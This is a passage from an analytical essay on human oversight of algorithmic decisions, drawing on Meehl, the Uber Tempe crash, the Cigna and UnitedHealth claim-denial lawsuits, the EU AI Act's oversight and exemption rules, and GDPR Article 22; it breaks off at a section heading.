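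An algorithm is easier to check for discrimination than a person only if someone keeps the data and lets outsiders examine the system. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein acknowledge this and call for rules that would require it. The Houston teachers could not inspect the algorithm used to evaluate them, which left them no better off than a job applicant facing an evasive recruiter. Language models have also weakened part of the argument since 2018, because it is much harder to work out which facts such a model relies on than to read the weights in a simple formula. An auditor can still test the model by changing the name on an application and running it again.

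Giving a human the final say makes an audit of the algorithm less informative. Even if an investigator establishes that a ranking treats men and women alike, she still has to ask the recruiter for his reasons when he picks one person from the top twenty.

### Broken legs

Meehl himself described the best-known exception to following the formula. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. You then learn that he has just broken his leg. You would be foolish to stick with the formula, which has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data.

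Catherine Taylor lost her housing assistance because of a mistaken background check. Hers was close to a "broken leg" case, in which a person can see a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks. A defender of human review can fairly say that a system that nobody may correct will get every case like hers wrong.

Meehl's supporters reply that people see broken-leg exceptions too often. A manager who feels that a candidate has "something about him" thinks he has spotted one, but the hiring study suggests that he usually hasn't. Kuncel and colleagues cite research in which experts' insights beyond what a formula captured typically added little or nothing to their accuracy.

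Unlike a hunch, a broken leg is a fact that other people can verify and that nearly settles the question by itself. That suggests a compromise in which a reviewer may overrule the software because of a specific, checkable fact it did not have, but not because she weighs the same facts differently. The compromise would have helped Catherine Taylor, but it would also rule out much of what professionals now call judgment. A doctor could object that some real warning signs, such as a patient who just looks ill, are hard to write down.

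### Goals that the score leaves out

An algorithm may be excellent at predicting something that is only part of what matters. The hiring test was good at finding people who would stay, but a manager may also want someone who will train new colleagues or get on with a difficult team. A New York judge was supposed to consider only the risk of missed court dates, but might reasonably have worried about violence, or about a defendant who would lose his job if jailed for a month. If so, some apparent mistakes were decisions made for other reasons. The bail researchers therefore tested their algorithm against other outcomes, including rearrest for violent crime, and it still did better than the judges. However, they could not measure a judge's concern about a defendant's job.

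Medicine has the same problem, since a correct diagnosis doesn't settle whether to operate. Nori and colleagues counted the cost of tests, but they say a practical system must also consider how invasive and uncomfortable a test is and how long the patient can wait. An 80-year-old, for example, may prefer not to know exactly which cancer she has if finding out requires surgery.

Supporters of the algorithm can answer that its owners should add the missing goals to the score. This works when the owners can measure a goal and agree on how much it counts, and it lets everyone see the trade-off. It doesn't work for the 80-year-old, because her own wishes should settle the matter, and she has a better claim to decide than the doctor.

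None of this gives a doctor a reason to replace the system's estimate of the odds with her own. She can accept that the lump is probably cancer and still advise against the operation. Her signature on the form does not show whether she overruled the forecast or the goal, so a hospital that wants to know whether her judgment helps will have to ask her to record which one.

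## The case that the human is kept to take the blame

Critics suspect that what an institution often gains by keeping a person in the loop is someone to blame, besides the system's maker or owner, when the system fails. Until then, they think, the person's presence reassures regulators and the public. Defenders of human judgment and defenders of algorithms both assume instead that the institution keeps the person there to get better or fairer decisions.

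### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the term to people blamed for systems they had little control over. The metaphor reverses who benefits, because a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

Elish studied well-known accidents and their press coverage. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators misjudged what the reactor was doing, partly because a panel light suggested a valve had closed when it was stuck open. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They stalled the aircraft, and 228 people died. In both cases people made mistakes, but the system had made those mistakes likely.

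A person may end up in this role "accidentally or intentionally", according to a summary of Elish's argument by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry. Her idea therefore doesn't imply that institutions keep a person in the loop *in order to* have someone to blame. Accident reports alone cannot prove that stronger claim.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the car and take over if the automation failed. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023).

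Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, the television station KTNV reported. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to the public broadcaster LAist.

Uber faced no criminal charge, and the county attorney who reviewed its role announced in 2019 that she saw no basis for criminal liability. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms, so no civil jury weighed the company's share of the fault against the driver's.

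The safety board did examine Uber's share of the responsibility. Uber's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own computer was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. The board gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors.

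Tempe is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because the crash was not wholly beyond Vasquez's control. The board thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to brake. The complaint is about how the law divided the blame. Uber had designed a job that meant watching, for hours, a car that rarely needed help, but only the person doing that job got a criminal sentence.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* classifies the ways human-in-the-loop arrangements fail. Many of these failures are outside the human's control, and the paper urges lawmakers to account for this when they assign responsibility, to avoid "scapegoating".

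### Green's argument against oversight rules

The Tempe driver worked for a private company, but Green (2021) makes a related argument about public bodies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, and he blames the rules themselves. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" review by people who understand the tool. All of them rely on a person to notice when the algorithm is wrong and overrule it.

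Green then makes the empirical claim that people mostly can't do this, because they accept bad recommendations and reject good ones. Working conditions make it harder. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that the people who oversee systems like Gmail's spam protection "are on a tight schedule". In *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, Green and Kak (2021) point out that the arrangement is also odd, because institutions adopted many of these algorithms to make up for human failings and then asked humans to compensate for the algorithms' flaws.

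Green also argues that if oversight doesn't work, a rule requiring it is worse than useless, because it makes a flawed tool easier to adopt. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a proprietary risk score at sentencing, partly because they remained free to disagree with it. The tool's defenders can then answer doubts about its accuracy by saying that a judge has the last word, which removes the pressure to fix or abandon it. If a decision is later challenged, the vendor can say that its product only advises, and the agency can blame the official who signed off.

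Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight would work. Second, the public must be able to review that justification, and the agency needs democratic approval before it adopts the tool. A welfare office that wanted caseworkers to check a fraud score would first have to find out whether they can spot a false accusation.

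The proposal puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, but it also needs to compare the flawed tool with officials deciding unaided. An agency that fails the test goes back to those officials, and their decisions may be worse than the tool's. Green's second stage is also hard to apply outside government, because elected bodies don't vote on which tools a private company such as a health insurer installs.

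### Nine jobs for one person

Crootof, Kaminski and Price are less pessimistic than Green about human reviewers but more critical of how lawmakers use them. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old engineers' list of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They say policymakers fall into it when they worry about what an algorithm can't do and add a human to the process, assuming the combination will have the strengths of both when it may have the weaknesses of both.

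They distinguish nine jobs that a human in the loop might be there to do. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Job | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or a poor fit with the situation | A radiologist rejects a false nodule |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | A safety driver brakes |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An official explains a refusal |
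| Dignitary | Treat the affected person with respect | A caseworker hears a claimant out |
| Accountability | Carry liability or censure | A patient can sue the doctor who signed |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has considered the case, or represent human values | A letter carries a doctor's signature |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A second officer must confirm an arrest |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | A train keeps its driver |
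| Interface | Help people deal with the system | A clerk helps a customer use it |

The jobs given to a human reviewer require different people and sometimes conflict. A person who corrects errors needs their own information and time to use it, and a person who is there to slow decisions down can't have a quota. Giving a claimant a respectful hearing requires contact with the claimant, but a person kept to take the blame only has to be named.

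A statute that requires human review without specifying the reviewer's role lets the institution choose it. The institution has a strong incentive to choose the cheapest role, and accountability and stand-in roles require little more than a signature. The institution can then comply on paper even if the reviewer corrects no errors, hears from nobody affected and never slows a decision. Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the human and the machine as one system, starting by deciding what the human is for.

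### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per denial

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how Cigna met that requirement for some low-cost tests and treatments. A program called PxDx checked each claim against a list of the conditions for which Cigna would pay for the procedure. Cigna's doctors then signed off on the mismatches in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that clearing a batch of 50 took about 10 seconds.

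Internal records showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, was one patient who did appeal after Cigna called his $350 vitamin D test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the file and found that he had needed the test. California's newer law, SB 1120, requires a clinician to make such denials, but it would help a patient like him only if the clinician opened the file.

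Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that it had failed to examine claims individually as state law requires. Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. The judge later accepted that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

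By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). A parallel suit over PxDx was under way in Connecticut. The California court had not yet decided whether the reviews were lawful.

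### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The second dispute concerns older patients who need rehabilitation after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others and projects how many days of care the patient should need. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, received about 19 days of covered rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

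Lokken's estate and other patients or their families allege that UnitedHealth breached its insurance agreements by using nH Predict to deny coverage. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that plan materials had said clinicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that members paid for a promised review and got nH Predict instead.

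The most damaging allegation is that naviHealth pressed its staff to follow the algorithm. Internal documents reported by the news site STAT set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection, and Potter writes that employees who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. An employee under that target might in theory be free to disagree with the projection, but only rarely.

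The most quoted figure, a "90% error rate", is weaker evidence. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no way to tell how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. Potter also notes that across all private Medicare plans in 2023, patients won more than 80% of appeals against refusals of advance approval. A high reversal rate is therefore normal and doesn't show that the algorithm did worse than human reviewers.

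UnitedHealth denies the allegations. Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that a spokesperson for Optum, the division that includes naviHealth, called the tool a guide for families and care providers that "is not used to make coverage determinations". The court has dismissed most of the claims, leaving mainly those about broken contractual promises. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, added the defence that courts may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. By then the court had not certified a class or ruled on whether nH Predict or a clinician made the decisions.

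Neither case fits Elish's idea neatly, because the plaintiffs sued the companies and not the reviewing doctors. If the allegations are true, the doctors' signatures made automated refusals look like clinical ones. The UnitedHealth suit gives some support to Crootof and colleagues. The plaintiffs can pursue a contract claim because the plan materials specified a job, deciding on coverage, and who would do it.

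### When responsibility makes people careful

Assigning blame to a reviewer need not be cynical, because someone who expects to answer for a mistake has a reason to look for it. In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those the researchers held accountable for accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias. Surgeons and pilots already work on much the same principle.

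Responsibility can only have this effect on a person who can act on it. She needs time to consider the case, information beyond the machine's answer and the power to reject that answer. A Cigna doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim without opening the file had neither time nor information, and fear of a lawsuit could not have given her more time. The naviHealth employees may have had both, but the alleged target would have left them little power to reject the machine's answer.

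What the person will be blamed for also matters. If her manager questions every override but never an acceptance, it is safer for her to agree with the software, as some Polish employment advisers apparently learned. Courts can create a similar pressure. Mock-jury experiments suggest that jurors judge a doctor partly by whether she followed the AI's advice.

Vasquez's case is harder to reconcile with this reply. She could see the road, she could reach the brake and nobody had told her not to use it, yet the prospect of prosecution did not keep her eyes on the road. Long, uneventful monitoring wears down attention whatever the penalty for a lapse. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. Vasquez could not have arranged either measure herself.

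## What the EU AI Act's human oversight rules require

The EU AI Act places human oversight duties on the organisations that build and use an AI system, rather than leaving everything to the person watching it. These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Article 14 sets out how the provider, which develops the system, must design it for human oversight, and Article 26 sets out how the deployer, which uses it, must organise that oversight.

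### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. It is therefore an extra safeguard, and a provider can't use it to excuse a badly tested system. This partly answers Green's complaint that human oversight makes flawed tools easier to adopt.

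Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a credit model might have a built-in check that blocks a score when a figure is missing from the file. The provider might also instruct the bank to have a trained officer recheck a sample of refused applications.

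Paragraph 4 lists five abilities the overseer must have. The examples in the table are for a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs.

| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and spot malfunctions | Notice that the tool gives every foreign degree a low score |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a high rank doesn't prove a candidate is good |
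| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "82" is a percentage or a position in the list |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview the candidate in 340th place |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Halt the ranking after an update scrambles employment dates |

The provider must enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple tool may need less than a complex one. Paragraph 4 requires only that overseers be able to do these things, so a recruiter who never overrides a ranking does not put the provider in breach.

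Paragraph 5 is much stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which include some of the most likely users of the technology.

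### Oversight without approval of each decision

Only paragraph 5 of Article 14 makes a decision wait for a human. It forbids any "action or decision" until two people have confirmed the biometric match, whereas paragraph 4 requires that overseers be "enabled" to override the system. The legislators could have applied the stricter wording to hiring and credit but did not.

Other parts of the Act support this reading. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must tell people when an Annex III system is used to "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about them, which implies that some systems will make the decision themselves. The Commission's *Employment*, a page of draft examples, includes an online tutoring platform that automatically suspends a tutor's account for a month if the tutor's score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and closes the account if the low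 ratings persist. The Commission classifies this system as high-risk, so the Act regulates it but does not ban it.

Article 26 adds another biometric rule to those in Article 14. When police use software to identify a suspect from recorded footage, it bars them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the match. In most cases they also need authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They must request it within 48 hours. Outside biometric identification, the Act requires that people can oversee and override a system, but not that a person makes each decision.

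Paragraph 3 could still require human approval in advance in some cases, because oversight has to match the risk. Suppose a benefits system can stop a family's rent payments overnight, and they could lose their home before anyone reverses the mistake. An official who can only correct decisions afterwards hardly provides effective oversight, so a regulator could reasonably insist on prior approval, even though the Act has no general rule requiring it. The GDPR separately restricts solely automated decisions, so an organisation can comply with the AI Act and still breach the GDPR by making decisions without human involvement.

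### How a tool escapes the high-risk class

Article 14 does not apply at all if a system on the Annex III list qualifies for an exemption. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, such a system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider has to show that the system is intended for at least one of four purposes:

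- to perform a narrow procedural task;
- to improve the result of something a person has already done;
- to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the case;
- to prepare for an assessment.

In draft guidelines published in May 2026, the Commission rejected the argument that a CV-ranking tool is not high-risk because the recruiter makes the decision and the ranking only prepares for it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that under the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor the area of its use. Another firm, Hogan Lovells, adds that human involvement may still be relevant when a provider assesses whether one of the four conditions applies. According to Cuatrecasas, also a law firm, a system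 that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation does not count as preparatory.

In the Commission's hiring examples, a tool that picks out the "top 5 candidates" is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because they rely on its ranking as a main input. The exempt examples are tools that extract information from CVs into a searchable database, check a lawyer's membership number with the bar association, book interviews, or look for bias in anonymised records of past hiring, none of which involves comparing applicants' merits.

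A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. The software vendor Airia describes profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's work performance, economic situation or behaviour. Excluding it makes sense because the exemption's four conditions mostly describe work that leaves the evaluation of a person to somebody else, whereas profiling is itself an evaluation. In one of the Commission's examples, a background-checking tool labels applicants low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but the employer may drop high-risk applicants before the caseworker gets to them. Most tools that rank people by their CVs probably profile people too.

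The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, but it does not need anyone's approval. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) calls this a "notable protection gap" because a tool that its maker intends only as support can still steer the decision if the person using it relies on it too much. The paper suggests that providers should have to address automation bias in their self-assessment before they can claim the exemption.

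The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on preventing circumvention. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

### One CV-ranking tool, from vendor to employer

Suppose a supermarket chain uses a software company's CV-ranking tool to sort 600 applications for one post. The software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The summary of the provider's duties below draws on Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, and the deployer's duties come from Article 26. If the company first sells the tool after the high-risk rules start to apply, their main duties are as follows.

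| Stage | Software company | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Assess whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, sign a declaration, add the CE marking and register the tool | None |
| Before use | Supply instructions, including any oversight measures for the chain to carry out | Choose overseers, and inform affected workers and their representatives |
| During use | Keep the logs it controls | Follow the instructions, check that the data it feeds in are relevant and representative, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about the tool |
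| If the tool proves risky | Correct it | Stop using it, and tell the provider and the authorities |

The chain must assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Poland's employment offices, where some managers forbade overrides, would not have met this requirement. The Act does not define "support", which could reasonably include enough time to do the job.

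Article 26 also leaves the chain free to organise its staff. One recruiter could approve every rejection, or a manager could review a sample of rejected CVs each week and change the settings if good applicants keep ranking near the bottom. Either arrangement could comply, so the chain may be able to reject 580 people without anyone opening their files.

The main limit is that the chain must follow the instructions of the software's provider, including any that call for a person to check every rejection. In practice, the provider may therefore decide how much human review applicants get. It has a reason to ask for little, since a tool that needs many reviewers is hard to sell. But asking for a lot would let it blame the chain for not following the instructions.

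The chain might instead use a general-purpose chatbot to rank the CVs. Giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose would make the chain a provider under Article 25, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's original maker would normally have to supply documentation and technical access. But under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the maker is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The chain could therefore have to prove that the model is safe without being able to inspect it.

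#### The impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The supermarket chain is probably exempt, but a city council that used the same tool would not be. The council would have to identify who could be harmed and how, describe its human oversight, and say what it would do if that harm occurred.

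A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants would have to do the same. Since the 2026 amendments, a deployer that has already carried out a data protection impact assessment can reuse the relevant parts of it.

#### The applicant's right to an explanation

A rejected applicant may be able to demand an explanation from the chain. The right described in the European Commission's *Article 86* covers decisions that are based on the output of most Annex III systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. The applicant must also believe that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The chain must then explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision.

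The Article 86 right to an explanation applies even if a person made the final decision. An honest explanation might be that the tool ranked the applicant 212th and the recruiter read only the top twenty applications. That would tell her more than a standard rejection letter, but Article 86 does not entitle her to a new decision or to one made by a person.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations of AI decisions must enable people to challenge them effectively. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, the right to explanation in Article 86 will probably have limited practical impact because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right.

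#### The fines

Under Article 99, a company that breaks its duties as a provider or deployer of a high-risk system faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A chain with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €60 million for leaving oversight to untrained staff, and none of that money would go to the rejected applicant. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower figure. Articles 27 and 86 are not on the list of duties that carry these fines, so the penalty for ignoring them depends mainly on national law.

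### What the 2026 amendments changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It delayed the rules for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The rules will therefore apply to the CV-ranking tool from December 2027 and generally to a radiologist's image-reading software from August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the rules were delayed mainly because the technical standards that companies needed to demonstrate compliance were not ready.

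The regulation did not amend Article 14 or Article 26. It added three paragraphs to Article 6 that clarify when AI in regulated products counts as high-risk, but did not change the exemption in Article 6(3). The Commission had proposed ending the requirement for providers to register exempt systems. Cooley reports that the legislators rejected this and simplified the registration instead.

Some other amendments still affect human oversight. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must decide where it can limit the Act's requirements for AI in products on the grounds that other EU law protects people at least as well. It may limit Article 14, so designers of medical AI could eventually face a different oversight rule. This power doesn't cover deployers' duties under Article 26. The amendments also weakened a general duty to ensure staff understand AI. Organisations must now support their staff's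 learning but don't have to guarantee a particular level of understanding. Overseers of high-risk systems still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires.

The largest gap concerns older systems. If a provider first sells a type of system before the start date, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model and the deployers who use them. If a ranking tool first went on sale in 2027 and its design had not changed, a supermarket chain could buy it in 2029 and have no duty under the Act to appoint a trained overseer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

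Many tools will probably lose this protection quickly because software companies update their products often. Replacing the language model inside a ranking tool would presumably be a significant change to its design, but the regulation is not clear on this. A company could also delay a useful improvement to keep its exemption.

The amendments did not postpone the right to an explanation under Article 86, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027. An employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so the right does not yet cover any.

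### The draft standard for human oversight

Article 14 gives providers little practical detail on how to design for oversight. A European standard, prEN 18229-3, is meant to supply it. The German standards institute DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 as part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The public enquiry in Germany ran until 7 October, according to DIN. Next, the European committee has to deal with the comments and the national standards bodies have to approve a final text. The standard will be voluntary. Authorities will presume that a provider that follows it complies with the parts of Article 14 it covers, but only after the Commission lists a final version in the EU's *Official Journal*.

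DIN sells the full draft, but the free table of contents shows that it divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. For a CV-ranking tool, that could mean checking last week's rejections, intervening when an alert shows that the share of women on the shortlist has dropped, or watching the rankings as they come in. None of these involves approving each decision in advance. That requirement seems to appear only in the part on remote biometric identification, which calls for technical measures to prevent "unreviewed identification outputs" and for reviewers to be independent of one another.

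The draft sets requirements for four ways of intervening: disregard, override, reversal and transition to a safe state. A recruiter disregards the ranking by reading the CVs herself. She overrides it by moving the candidate in 340th place onto the shortlist. She reverses a decision by withdrawing a rejection that has already gone out, and the software has to make this possible. A safe state for this tool might be a pause that leaves every application intact.

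Other clauses cover reaction time, overload and situations in which people cannot intervene in real time. These requirements would have been relevant to Uber's test car in Tempe. A designer who first asks how long a person has to react may conclude that the system needs an automatic brake as well as an overseer.

### Whether awareness of automation bias is enough

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system, known as automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this as too weak, because people can know about a bias and still have it. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a notice requirement, which a short on-screen warning might satisfy. During drafting, the European Parliament had called for training and safeguards to "overcome" automation bias, but the final text requires only that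 overseers be enabled to remain aware of it.

The duty also falls on the provider, which has less control over the problem than the deployer. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but tiredness, workload and training also affect how much people rely on a machine, and the deployer controls much of that. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think authorities should read it as covering the bias, since the two articles divide responsibility for the same oversight.

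Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject advice from an algorithm that is more accurate than a person. A provider that concentrates on automation bias could encourage overseers to override too often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest the legislators may have preferred that error because it at least leaves humans in charge. But overseers who reject correct advice can still deny an applicant a job or a borrower a loan.

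Enforcement is difficult too. One bad approval does not show that an overseer was biased, because she may have considered the case and got it wrong. To show a pattern, an authority would need many decisions or an experiment. It would also need to know which decisions were right, and people may disagree about that. Suppose a tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below a fairness threshold of 80% that the provider has chosen. The employer may still believe that the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law does not generally depend on a fixed ratio. These figures alone do not show whether the overseer who accepted the list relied too much on the tool.

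Article 14 is best read as requiring more than awareness of automation bias. Paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour does not make it so. Laux and Ruschemeier favour this reading. They argue that if awareness alone proves insufficient, providers and deployers should have to use measures that research has shown to reduce the bias. The article's vague wording also has an advantage. Researchers are still working out what causes the bias and what reduces it, so a statute that prescribed one remedy might have fixed a poor one in law.

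Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that standards bodies would want to prescribe anything so costly for every high-risk system. The draft standard does contain a clause on testing for automation bias, separate from the one on awareness. If the final version makes testing a firm requirement, providers that rely on the standard will probably need to do more than display a warning on the screen.

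This reply works better for providers than for deployers. A software company can test its interface on rested volunteers, but the supermarket chain decides whether a recruiter gets a week or an afternoon to deal with 600 applications. The phrase "necessary support" in Article 26 is the best basis for challenging an impossible workload, but authorities have yet to enforce it.

Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical form of proof, and suggest that experts could check the time stamps on decisions. If the system recorded when a reviewer opened and closed each file, it would be easy to spot one who worked as fast as Cigna's doctors. But the chain may be free to delete its logs after six months, possibly before a rejected applicant has any reason to suspect that nobody read her CV.

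## When human involvement counts under European data protection law

The AI Act may let a supermarket chain reject 580 applicants without anyone opening their files, but the chain must also comply with Article 22 of the GDPR. Whether that article's ban on solely automated decisions covers the rejections depends largely on whether the chain's recruiter played a meaningful part in them. Regulators and courts have gradually worked out how to judge this.

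### From France in 1978 to the GDPR

France's data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on a computer-generated profile of their personality. Companies and public bodies could use such a profile as long as it was not the sole basis for their decision.

The European Union adopted a similar rule in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which covered decisions based "solely" on the automated evaluation of such things as creditworthiness or performance at work. Lazcoz and de Hert write that authorities seldom enforced the rule, few people understood it and organisations easily got round it. The GDPR, which replaced the directive in May 2018, kept the word "solely" in its Article 22.

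### What Article 22 prohibits

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. Ending a person's contract has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of online credit as examples of similarly significant effects.

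The CJEU held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not anyone invokes it. The court rejected the reading that people have to object first, which the article's phrase "right not to be subject to" could support.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may make a solely automated decision if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights;
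- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, Article 22 doesn't list the safeguards, but the CJEU held that they include the same three rights. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

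Companies can be fined for ignoring these safeguards. Lazcoz and de Hert cite the example of Foodinho, a food delivery platform that used algorithms to manage its riders. The Italian data protection authority fined it €2.6 million in 2021 for violations that included relying on the contract exception without providing the required safeguards.

### What an organisation gains by adding a person

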